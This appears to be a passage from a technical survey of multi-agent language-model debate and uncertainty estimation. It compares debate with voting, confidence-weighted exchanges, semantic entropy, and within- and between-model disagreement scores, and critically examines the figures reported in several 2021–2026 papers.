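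The paper also plots the average accuracy of individual solvers over five rounds and calls the lines essentially flat, as the theorem predicts. Most are, but Qwen fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. There may also have been a larger drop before the first plotted round, because single runs of Qwen averaged 81.4% on arithmetic, while the five debating solvers averaged 54.0% in round 1. If round 1 comes after the solvers first exchange answers, as the paper's notation suggests, reading the other answers lowered accuracy much more than a martingale allows. The practical advice to vote first still holds, but the martingale explanation looks incomplete.

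Earlier work often found that debate beats voting. Choi and colleagues trace part of their disagreement with those results to how a program extracts the final answer from each response. With an older extraction method, Qwen scored 75.3% with debate and 67.0% with voting on school mathematics. When the solvers had to write their answers in a fixed format, it scored 88.7% with debate and 94.0% with voting. Some of debate's apparent benefit may have come from tidier formatting.

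In a few repeat tests with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and with GPT-4, voting was again about level with debate or slightly ahead on most sets. Giving the solvers different professional roles made debate better on medical questions, 84.2% against 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but a plain vote is still the right comparison to run on newer models.

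Two further experiments show that debate works better when right answers are protected. In one, the experimenters locked a solver's answer as soon as it was right, which requires knowing the correct answer. This raised Qwen's accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from about 50% to 68.3%. In practical versions, solvers either kept an answer that matched the previous majority or adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. These versions averaged 76.3% after two rounds, much better than ordinary debate but just below the 76.9% from voting once.

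### When a message brings new evidence

An exchange can raise accuracy when a message contains something the receiver didn't already have. If one solver has found the newspaper report of the bridge's opening, the others can read it and correct themselves. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost*, write the effect of a message $m$ on a solver's odds of being right as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right}\mid m)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid m)} = \log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} + \log\frac{P(m\mid\text{right})}{P(m\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

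This is Bayes' rule with the question held fixed. A solver with a 60% chance of being right starts at odds of 1.5. A message that doubles the odds raises that chance to 75%, and one that halves them lowers it to 43%. The last term can be negative even when the message is sound, if the solver misreads it or adopts the wrong part of it.

The same paper explains why a second message from the same model usually adds little. Two runs can phrase their reasoning differently and still contain mostly the same information, so a receiver that has read one message learns little from the other. A message from a different model helps only if it adds information to what the receiver has already read. This overlap between messages is analogous to correlated errors between solvers.

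Qiao and colleagues had pairs of models debate mathematics problems for five rounds, sampling five answers from each solver in each round. They left out the final vote so that any improvement had to come from the solvers themselves. Disagreement between the two solvers generally fell during the debate, whether or not they were converging on the right answer. In the successful pairs, each solver's own answers also stayed consistent across samples. In the failed pairs, including some with Llama models, the solvers moved closer together, but each kept giving varied answers, which cancelled the benefit.

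They then trained solvers to use each other's messages better. The training rewarded a solver when its message made the other's next answers more accurate, and gave less weight to responses that the model had generated with low probability. In a pair with an older 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a newer 4-billion one, the older model's average accuracy rose from 54.8% to 66.5%. The newer, stronger model performed about as well as it had before training, and pairs of identical models gained little. So the training mostly helped a weak solver learn from a strong one, and these results don't show that the pair could solve problems the strong one couldn't. Under ordinary training, without these signals, some solvers came to write short replies that only endorsed the other's answer, and their agreement therefore carried almost no information.

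Another way to make room for evidence is to have solvers look for the exact point where they disagree. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, set up two models as consultants to a weaker judge. In each turn, a consultant reads the other's argument, identifies the disputed premise or step (the *crux*), and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange stops when they agree or run out of turns, and the judge then gives the final answer. For comparison, they ran an adversarial debate in which each consultant had to defend its first answer to the end.

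On three sets of expert-level questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time after the collaborative exchange and 49.2% after the adversarial debate. The test used only questions on which the consultants started with different answers and one of them was right, so choosing between the two at random would score 50%. The adversarial debate gave the judge no advantage over chance. After the collaborative exchange, the judge was still wrong more than a third of the time, even though one consultant had started with the right answer. These rates don't cover questions on which both consultants start with the same mistake.

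The team calls this danger an *agreement trap*, in which both consultants end on the wrong answer and the judge usually accepts it. The team also offers a proof that collaboration beats debate for weak judges if the consultants are reasonably calibrated. But the proof's calibration score compares a consultant's belief with its own choice, so a consultant that is certain of a wrong answer and chooses it gets a perfect score. The experiment is better evidence for the method than the proof is.

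### When confidence travels with the answer

An exchange can also help solvers without adding any new facts, if the right solvers are more confident and the others give their answers more weight. In the earlier example, if each right answer adds 0.8 counts and each wrong answer adds 0.5, the expected belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 64.0% after one round. If the wrong solvers are the more confident ones and the weights are swapped, it falls to 55.9%.

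*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version. In the same counting model, if higher-confidence answers are more often right, weighting by confidence makes the expected belief in the right answer rise over the rounds. This requires discrimination but not calibration, since only the relative weights matter, and the discrimination has to exist among solvers answering the *same* question. A model with high confidence on easy questions and low confidence on hard ones can have a good AUROC overall even if its solvers' confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the hard questions.

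Zhu and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to attach a score from 0 to 10 to each answer and to take account of the scores they read. The training rewarded right answers and honest scores. They also started the debate by sampling ten answers and picking five that included as many different answers as possible, instead of using five random ones.

With both changes, debate beat a plain vote on all eight reported test sets for both models. Some gains were tiny, such as 68.8% against 68.6% for Llama on sentence completion, and others were larger, such as 61.9% against 54.8% for Qwen on formal logic. But the plain vote used untrained solvers, so part of the gain could come from training. A fairer comparison is with solvers trained to pick the best answer but not rewarded for honest confidence. The version with confidence beat them in 15 of 16 cases, often by a point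 or two, which is decent evidence that the confidence scores carried useful information, at least among copies of one model that had learned a common scale.

The case for diversity is weaker. Picking varied answers raised the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen. That rise is surprisingly large because the average number of different answers went up by only 0.16, so about three in four of the added answers would have to be right. Without the confidence training, debates that started from varied answers did worse than a plain vote on several datasets. In ordinary debates, the correlation between the variety of the first answers and the benefit of debating was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. Both correlations are statistically significant with more than 26,000 debates, but they are too small to help predict which debates will succeed.

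Confidence has an influence even when nobody states it as a number. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, followed panels of five solvers, all runs of the same model with varied prompts, through five rounds of discussion. They used GPT-5.4 Mini and two Qwen models, and described the discussion with a formula from the study of human opinion:

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Bigl[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,b_j(t)\Bigr].$$

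Here $s_i$ is solver $i$'s first belief, $b_i(t)$ is its belief at round $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to solver $j$. The constant $\gamma_i$ measures how strongly it holds to its first belief, and $\alpha_i$ measures how much of its current belief it keeps. When beliefs settle under this formula, the result is a weighted average of the first beliefs. Discussion can shift weight between solvers, but it can't make the panel more confident in an answer than its most confident member was at the start.

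The formula fitted the observed discussions well, with weights that changed from question to question. Bause and colleagues conclude that a discussion can beat a fixed average when it shifts enough weight to the best solver for that question to make up for the lost variety. In their tests, the weight tended to go to the solver whose first belief was most concentrated, especially relative to the other solvers. A statistical model predicted whether a given solver would become the most influential with 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for always guessing "no" in a panel of five. More competent solvers tended to have more influence, but so did solvers whose assigned role made them sound sure. The panels consistently ended in consensus despite varied first opinions, so a unanimous final round may reflect the opinion of only one confident solver.

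In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), solvers work in sequence and pass their confidence to the next solver instead of sharing it in a group discussion. For example, one solver might identify the engineer who built a bridge, and a second might use that name to find the engineer's birthplace. The first passes on its answer, its evidence and a probability that the answer is right, so that the second can decide whether to rely on the answer or search again.

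Both solvers learn their probabilities from questions with known answers. Training rewards right answers and adds a reward of $1-(y-c)^2$, or 1 minus the Brier error, for a probability $c$ when the outcome is $y$. A further penalty pulls the number itself towards the outcome. The second solver trains on reports the first one wrote, including their mistakes. To encourage the second solver to use the probability in a report, the method hides that number, checks which words of the response become more or less likely, and gives those words more weight in training.

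A chain of solvers that doesn't pass on a learned probability can do worse than a single solver. Averaged over three sets of multi-step questions, a single solver trained only to give right answers scored 50.5%, and a pair trained the same way scored 47.5%. Fan and colleagues report that passing on a learned probability improved both accuracy and calibration in three arrangements, and that altering the probability changed what the second solver did. The system's final confidence comes from training against known outcomes, so unlike a vote share, it doesn't automatically rise when the solvers agree.

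### Keep the first answers

The working rule is to record each solver's independent answer, with any stated confidence, before the solvers see each other's answers, and to use that record for the confidence estimate. After a debate, the final vote share reflects both what the solvers found separately and how readily they switched to each other's answers, and the two can't be separated without the first answers. The panel may still debate if tests show that debate gives better answers. The section on escalation covers whether a particular question is worth debating.

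Some evidence suggests that solvers' early responses help predict whether the final answer will be right. Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *On the Uncertainty of Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compared a single solver with four multi-solver arrangements, using five open models and six sets of tasks. The single solver was the most accurate in 13 of the 30 combinations of model and task set. Much of what predicted success or failure was already visible in the first round, and for the Qwen models, strong disagreement in that round was among the best predictors of a wrong answer. For the Llama models, however, more uncertainty in the second round was associated with right answers. In the study's debates, later solvers could read earlier solvers' responses within the first round, so even the first-round responses were not fully independent.

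Recording answers "before any exchange" also means recording all of them before anyone selects some for a debate. If ten runs split 7–1–1–1, the procedure of Zhu and colleagues would pick five answers that split 2–1–1–1, and this selection alone would lower the leading answer's vote share from 0.7 to 0.4.

Recording the votes from before and after a debate is most useful when the debate overturns the first majority. Suppose four solvers first answer 1874 and one answers 1881, and all five finish on 1881. The vote share for 1881 rises from 0.2 to 1.0, but neither share is the probability that 1881 is right. The dissenter may have produced a newspaper report as evidence, or may just have sounded sure. If the system stores both votes, one can check how often such reversals were right on questions with known answers. A system that stores only the final vote would treat this case like any other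 unanimous one.

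## Measuring disagreement

Once the panel's first answers are on record, the next step is to compute a score for how much the solvers disagree. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Sample answers from every solver, preferably several from each.
2. Normalise them: extract the final answer and write it in a standard form, so that 26 and 26.00 count as the same number.
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
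4. Count the answers in each group.
5. Compute a score from the counts.

The simplest score is the vote share. The other common one is entropy. If a share $p_j$ of the answers falls in group $j$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the *nat*. Entropy is zero when all the answers fall in one group and $\ln n$ when $n$ answers fall in $n$ different groups.

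### Grouping answers by meaning

Suppose we ask five solvers when a railway bridge opened, and they reply "1874", "it opened in 1874", "May 1874", "1871" and "1881". Disagreement scores depend on which of these replies count as the same answer.

| Grouping rule | Split | Vote share | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1–1–1–1–1 | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Same meaning, including precision | 2–1–1–1 | 0.4 | 1.33 |
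| Same year | 3–1–1 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Same decade | 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

The third rule is the right one here because the answer should be a year. A question about the exact day would need a stricter rule.

When the answers are numbers or option letters, normalising them is enough to group nearly all equivalent answers. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, sampled five answers to each of 130 prompts from four models and computed the entropy of the normalised answers. Its AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o, which made few errors, to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from grouping by meaning, because the comparison method also grouped answers by exact match. It therefore gives little support to the paper's conclusion that grouping by meaning adds nothing on such tasks.

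Answers written as full sentences have to be compared by meaning. The best-known score that does this is *semantic entropy*. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it for repeated answers from one model. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other. To check this, a smaller language model reads the question with both answers and labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction, once in each direction. The question is included because an answer such as "Paris" makes a claim only in response to a question.

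The original method adds up the probabilities of the sentences in each group and takes the entropy of the totals. In the paper's example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats if these count as three answers and 0.33 if the first two count as one.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version of semantic entropy that uses counts instead of probabilities, for models whose providers don't reveal the probabilities. This version performed about as well as the original. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy computed from ten answers had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without grouping. Those models are now several generations old, but with any model, semantic entropy can detect only wrong answers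 that vary from run to run, not an error that the model repeats every time.

If the test for whether two answers mean the same thing is too strict, it counts compatible answers as disagreement. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when BSkyB's digital service was launched, it answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The test put these in separate groups, so the score wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives a similar example with two correct descriptions of mammals. One adds "like humans and dogs", so the other doesn't entail it.

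If the test for whether two answers agree is too loose, it hides disagreement. When a model in Farquhar and colleagues' paper is asked what the drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. These answers differ by one letter, so a method that groups answers by overall similarity could easily treat them as the same.

Even the order of the answers can change how they are grouped. To save time, Kuhn and colleagues compare each new answer with only one member of each group. This assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, but the classifier that judges matches makes mistakes. If it matches A with B and B with C but not A with C, starting from B puts all three in one group, while starting from A gives a 2–1 split.

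Such errors aren't rare. Kuhn and colleagues checked their test by hand and found it right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several grouping methods with a human rater's groups. A language model, an entailment classifier and a method using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) agreed with the rater on 79% to 89% of pairs, and none was clearly best. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the entailment test with grouping based on distances between embeddings.

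If one answer is wrongly placed in its own group, a unanimous panel of five appears to split 4–1 and the entropy rises from 0 to 0.50, so it is worth reading a few dozen groupings by hand before trusting the scores.

### What vote share and entropy leave out

The splits 3–1–1 and 3–2 have the same vote share, 0.6, but different entropies:

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) = 0.95,$$

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4) = 0.67.$$

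The vote share does not depend on how the losing votes are spread. Entropy does, but higher entropy need not mean that the winning answer is less likely to be right. Suppose independent solvers choose the right option out of four 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. If all four options are equally likely to be right before the vote, each vote doubles the weight on its option. After a 3–1–1 split, the leading answer is right with probability $8/(8+2+2+1)$, or 62%. After a 3–2 split, the probability is $8/(8+4+1+1)$, or 57%. The 3–1–1 split has higher entropy, but its leading answer is slightly more likely to be right because no other option has more than one vote. On real questions, scattered answers may also indicate that the question is hard, which would make the leading answer less likely to be right.

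With five answers, entropy only breaks ties between splits with equal vote shares. With ten, the two scores can rank splits by disagreement in opposite orders. A 6–1–1–1–1 split has a higher vote share than a 5–5 split (0.6 against 0.5) but also higher entropy (1.23 against 0.69).

Neither score uses the solvers' reasons or the distance between their answers, so answers of 1874 and 1875 count as the same amount of disagreement as 1874 and 1920. Later sections cover scores that measure how similar the answers are, and features based on what the solvers disagree about.

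Both scores are also noisy with five answers, and can make the model look more certain than it is. If a model gives its most common answer 80% of the time, five runs are unanimous 33% of the time. The measured entropy is then zero, although the true entropy is at least 0.50. If a model gives two answers equally often, its true vote share is 0.5 and its true entropy is 0.69, but five runs give an average vote share of 0.69 and an average entropy of 0.58. With ten runs, the averages are 0.62 and 0.64.

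More runs of the same prompt reduce this error but can miss uncertainty that appears when the question is reworded. *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a model can confidently give a wrong answer and yet answer a reworded version correctly. Some of the runs should therefore use different wording.

### Splitting the total into within-model and between-model parts

If a panel contains several models and each answers several times, part of the total entropy comes from each model's own variation and the rest from differences between models. Let $p_{kj}$ be the share of model $k$'s answers in group $j$, and let $\bar p_j$ be the average of these shares over $K$ models. The total entropy is

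$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_j \bar p_j \ln \bar p_j = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\sum_j p_{kj}\ln \bar p_j.$$

Replacing $\ln \bar p_j$ with $\ln p_{kj} - \ln(p_{kj}/\bar p_j)$ splits this into two terms:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{within models}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\sum_j p_{kj}\ln\frac{p_{kj}}{\bar p_j}}_{\text{between models}}.$$

The inner sum in the second term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of model $k$ from the panel average. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The average of these divergences is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. It is also the *mutual information* between model and answer, which is how much learning which model gave an answer reduces uncertainty about that answer, on average. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on testing models with fewer questions, proves this equivalence for a model picked uniformly at random.

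Each row below shows how often two models answer 1874 and 1881.

| Model A | Model B | Total | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 80% / 20% | 20% / 80% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The pooled answers are evenly split in every row, so the total uncertainty is always $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Resampling either model alone would reveal none of this uncertainty in the first row and all of it in the second.

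The split requires several answers from each model. If each model answers only once, the within-model term is always zero and all the disagreement counts as between-model. Small samples also inflate the between-model term. If two identical models are equally likely to give either of two answers, and each answers five times, they show an average between-model disagreement of 0.06 by chance. One check is to shuffle the answers among the models many times and recompute the between-model disagreement each time. The observed value should be clearly higher than the shuffled ones.

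### Which part predicts errors

*CUSP* (Yu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested both the total and the between-model part on models that answer questions about images. The researchers sampled ten answers from each model and combined the models in groups of three. The total was best at detecting wrong answers for small open models, with an AUROC of 0.764, and for larger open models, with 0.906. The between-model part was best for commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, with 0.819.

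The number of models also mattered. As panels of small models grew from two members to eight, the AUROC of the total rose from 0.757 to 0.840, while that of the between-model part fell from 0.709 to 0.588, so it makes sense to record both scores and test them on the panel in use. The result for commercial models comes from twenty overlapping combinations of only six models, so it is weak evidence that the between-model score is needed for strong models in general.

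These figures use scaled scores. Yu and colleagues divide the total entropy by the logarithm of the number of groups, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Scaling reverses the order of the two splits above, with 3–2 now scoring 0.97 and 3–1–1 scoring 0.86. Two papers that both report "entropy" can therefore rank the same questions differently if only one of them scales it.

### Collaborative Entropy

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, propose a score called Collaborative Entropy. It adds the models' average semantic entropy to a weighted sum of their divergences from the panel average:

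$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k) + \sum_k w_k\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_k \,\|\, \bar p), \qquad \bar p = \sum_k w_k p_k.$$

Kullback–Leibler divergence is asymmetric, so the divergence from a model to the average generally differs from the divergence from the average to the model. Measuring from the model keeps the score finite, because the average includes every answer that any model gave. In the opposite direction, the divergence would be infinite whenever one model never gave an answer that another did.

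The paper presents this asymmetry as an advantage over Jensen–Shannon divergence. But with equal weights, the second term is the between-model term derived above, so $U$ is the entropy of the pooled answers.

Collaborative Entropy differs from the entropy of the weighted pool only when the weights are unequal, because its first term ignores them. If one model always answers 1874 and has a weight of 0.9, while another splits evenly between 1874 and a different answer and has a weight of 0.1, the entropy of the weighted pool is 0.20. Collaborative Entropy is 0.48 because it counts half of the second model's uncertainty instead of a tenth. This could help flag an uncertain model, but it doesn't measure the uncertainty of the weighted answer.

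Sun and colleagues tested the score on 200 trivia questions with three small models from 2024.

| Score | AUROC, two models | AUROC, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Average semantic entropy | 0.670 | 0.687 |
| Within-model term | 0.666 | 0.673 |
| Between-model term | 0.661 | 0.716 |
| Collaborative Entropy | 0.683 | 0.772 |

The first two rows should be identical, since the paper describes them as numerically equivalent, but they differ by up to 0.014. Collaborative Entropy's lead with two models is about the same size. Its lead with three models is more convincing. However, the answers were right 57.5% of the time with two models and 37.5% with three, so the rise from 0.683 to 0.772 doesn't show how much the third model helped. Collaborative Entropy was also no better than average semantic entropy for deciding which answers to withhold. With two models, keeping the most certain 80% of answers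 gave 59.3% accuracy, against 62.5% for average semantic entropy. With three models, both gave 39.4%.

The paper also reports a 39-point accuracy gain from a procedure that uses the score to reweight the models. The published steps can't explain this gain. They first put all of each model's probability on its top answer, then multiply the model's weight by one minus its entropy. The first step makes every model's entropy zero, so weights that start equal stay equal, and the procedure reduces to a plain vote among the models' top answers.

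### Choosing a subset that agrees

Divergence can also help decide which predictions to combine. *Simple Yet Effective* (Kruse, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) does this for yes/no questions with a method called MUSE. It samples ten answers from each model, uses the share of yes answers as a probability, and recomputes that probability many times from random resamples of the ten. MUSE then ranks the predictions by confidence, measured as distance from 0.5, and adds them in order, starting with the most confident. Both versions of the method first collect a minimum number of predictions. After that, the greedy version stops when the next prediction would raise disagreement by more than a set tolerance, while the conservative version continues only as long as each addition lowers a combined score for disagreement and average entropy. The final probability is a plain or weighted average of the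 chosen predictions.

The improvement in calibration that Kruse and colleagues report for MUSE depends on the baseline. On TruthfulQA, where the task was to judge whether a proposed answer is true, the version of MUSE that the paper highlights had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.38. Resampling the largest model gave a lower AUROC, 0.63, but also a lower ECE, 0.19. The paper bases its claim on a comparison with the probabilities that the largest model assigned to fixed "yes" and "no" sentences, which had an ECE of 0.57.

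On three hospital prediction tasks, MUSE ranked patients better than a plain average of all the models, but the plain average had a lower ECE. But some of the baseline figures are doubtful. For predicting stays of three days or more, the plain average has an ECE of 0.07 and a Brier score of 0.41. The reliability term can't exceed the ECE, and base-rate uncertainty can't exceed 0.25, so the Brier score should be at most about 0.32 unless the bins were very wide.

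Starting with the most confident prediction is risky because a confident model may be a poor one. On TruthfulQA, the conservative version selected Gemma 7B 64% of the time and the largest model 8%, although Gemma's resampled answers had an AUROC of only 0.52. As with picking answers for a debate, any disagreement score should come from the full set of predictions before selection.

### The names aleatoric and epistemic

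Sun et al. and Kruse et al. both call the within-model part aleatoric and the between-model part epistemic. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) also classes the semantic entropy of a single model as aleatoric, but its epistemic part is uncertainty about the model's own parameters, averaged over the parameter values that are plausible given the training data. A panel of models from different companies isn't a sample of those values.

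The formula doesn't establish what either part measures. A model that never learned the bridge's opening date may guess a different year in each run, and the formula counts this gap in its knowledge as within-model uncertainty. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that differences in style between models can inflate the between-model part. If every model learned the same wrong year, both parts are zero. Between-model disagreement should therefore be called epistemic only if there is evidence that it rises when the models lack knowledge and falls when they gain it.

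## Judging whether disagreement reflects real uncertainty

Disagreement should lower confidence in an answer when it arises because the solvers lack knowledge. But solvers can also disagree when all their answers are good, and agree when all their answers are wrong. A panel of five can end up in four situations:

| Case | Example | Pairs of solvers that disagree | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
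| Agreement on the truth | All five say a bridge opened in 1874, and it did | 0% | 0% |
| Shared error | All five say 1874, a misprint in a much-copied guidebook, but the bridge opened in 1876 | 0% | 100% |
| Missing knowledge | The bridge opened in 1874. Two solvers say so, and the others guess 1871, 1878 and 1881 | 90% | 60% |
| Several good answers | Asked for one component of the fire triangle (the three things a fire needs), two say heat, two say fuel and one says oxygen | 80% | 0% |

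A score computed from the votes alone cannot distinguish a shared error from agreement on the correct answer. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* makes this objection to most current methods, which measure only how consistent a model's answers are.

Suppose a panel of solvers is unanimous on 60 of 100 questions but wrong on 10 of those 60. Its unanimous answers are then right 83% of the time, and adding solvers that make the same errors doesn't change that. Even models from different companies often choose the same wrong option, so their unanimity is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would be if their errors were independent.

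### When disagreement equals error

Under one condition, the disagreement rate equals the error rate, so one could estimate how often solvers are wrong without knowing any right answers.

Let $q_k$ be the frequency with which solvers give answer $k$, and suppose that an answer given with frequency $q_k$ is right with probability $q_k$. Two solvers drawn independently both give answer $k$ with probability $q_k^2$, so

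$$P(\text{two solvers disagree}) = 1-\sum_k q_k^2.$$

Now draw one solver and compare it with the truth. It gives answer $k$ with probability $q_k$, and that answer is right with probability $q_k$, so

$$P(\text{one solver is wrong}) = 1-\sum_k q_k \cdot q_k = 1-\sum_k q_k^2.$$

The two are equal because the condition makes the truth behave like one more draw from the panel.

For example, take all the yes/no questions on which solvers split 80% to 20%. Two solvers picked at random disagree on 32% of them. If the condition holds, the more common answer is right on 80% of these questions, and a random solver errs on those 20% of the time. The more common answer is wrong on the other 20% of questions, and a random solver errs on those 80% of the time. A random solver's overall error rate is therefore $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, which matches the disagreement rate but is higher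 than the majority's error rate of 20%.

(With a small panel, it is better to count pairs of different solvers. In a 3–1–1 split, 7 of the 10 pairs disagree, while $1-\sum_k q_k^2$ gives 0.56 because it also pairs each solver with itself.)

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues proved this result in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021) after noticing the pattern in image classifiers. Two networks that are each wrong at a rate $\varepsilon$ could disagree at any rate from 0, if they make identical errors, to $2\varepsilon$, if they never err on the same image. In practice they disagreed at a rate close to $\varepsilon$, even when trained on the same images. The figures below are averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

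| What differed between the networks | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Networks trained on the same images had a disagreement rate about three percentage points lower than their error rate. This could be because sharing training data made them more likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

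Jiang and colleagues also proved that the gap between disagreement and error can't exceed a calibration error computed over all the answers, including the less common ones. For the networks that differed only in the order of their training images, the gap was 0.033 and the bound was 0.10.

### The circularity objection

The condition is itself a form of calibration, which is usually what one hopes to establish. Kirsch and Gal (2022) showed this with a much shorter proof in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. The disagreement rate is the error rate predicted from the panel's answer frequencies, so it matches the true error rate whenever that prediction is right on average. Checking the calibration on new questions requires their correct answers, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of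 their paper after reading a preprint of the note.

Calibration measured on one dataset may not carry over to new data. Assuming that it does is least safe on unfamiliar data and disputed questions, where an estimate of the error would be most useful. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured calibration on CIFAR-10 test images and on CINIC-10, which adds pictures of the same ten classes from another source. On both sets, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10.

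However, the error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement. Jiang and colleagues also trained networks on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks that had first learned from a large general image collection, disagreement roughly matched error except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Disagreement can therefore be a useful warning even when it isn't an accurate estimate of the error rate, but we can't tell from the theorem when to expect this.

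The equality usually fails for an overconfident panel. In the ten bridge questions that introduced calibration, two solvers disagree 35% of the time on average, but a randomly chosen solver is wrong at least 42% of the time.

Even when the two rates match, disagreement may be useless for finding errors. Suppose a panel answers 100 questions:

- On 75, all solvers agree on the truth.
- On 10, all solvers share an error.
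- On 15, the solvers divide equally among three good answers.

Suppose several solvers answer 100 questions. They all give the same wrong answer to 10 questions and the same correct answer to 75. On the other 15, they give different answers that are all correct, and two randomly chosen solvers disagree two thirds of the time. Two random solvers therefore disagree on an average of 10 questions out of 100, and each solver is wrong on 10. The disagreement rate equals the error rate, even though no solver is wrong on the questions where they disagree. A useful check has to compare error rates at different levels of disagreement.

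### Comparing a model with its peers

A single model can also repeat the same error in every run, and comparing its answers with those of other models may reveal the error. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* by measuring how similar a model's answers are to each other and to other models' answers.

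Take $n$ answers $r_1,\dots,r_n$ from the model under test and $n$ answers $r^{(i)}_1,\dots,r^{(i)}_n$ from each of $m$ comparison models. Let $s$ be the similarity of two answers, which the team computed from embeddings. Then

$$U_{\text{within}} = 1-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s(r_k,r_j),$$

$$U_{\text{total}} = 1-\frac{1}{m\,n^2}\sum_{i,k,j} s\bigl(r_k,r^{(i)}_j\bigr),$$

$$U_{\text{between}} = U_{\text{total}}-U_{\text{within}}.$$

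The team calls the within-model part aleatoric and the between-model part epistemic. If $s$ is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the total is the chance that an answer from the tested model disagrees with one from a comparison model. Suppose the tested model and one comparison model always say 1874, and another comparison model always says 1871. The total is 0.5, all of it between-model, because the within-model part is 0.

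The between-model part can be zero even when the models' answers differ. If the tested model outputs 1874 half the time and 1871 half the time, while the others always output 1874, the within-model part and the total are both 0.5, so the between-model part is zero.

The experiments used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on the first 100 prompts of ten tasks. A larger Llama model judged whether each answer was right. To keep the budgets equal, the within-model baseline used ten answers from one model and the total used two answers from each of the five. The table shows AUROC, averaged over the five models, for nine of the tasks.

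| Task | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.603 | 0.527 | 0.707 |
| NQ-open (questions from real users) | 0.676 | 0.533 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.716 | 0.520 | 0.753 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
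| QASPER (questions on scientific papers) | 0.610 | 0.531 | 0.642 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |

The paper's tables conflict on the tenth task, German-to-English translation. One implies that the total raised average AUROC from 0.742 to 0.867, while another gives 0.315 and 0.384.

The total did best on all nine tasks, while the between-model part did worse than the within-model part on six. These results favour comparing a model's answers directly with those of its peers, without subtracting the model's own variation.

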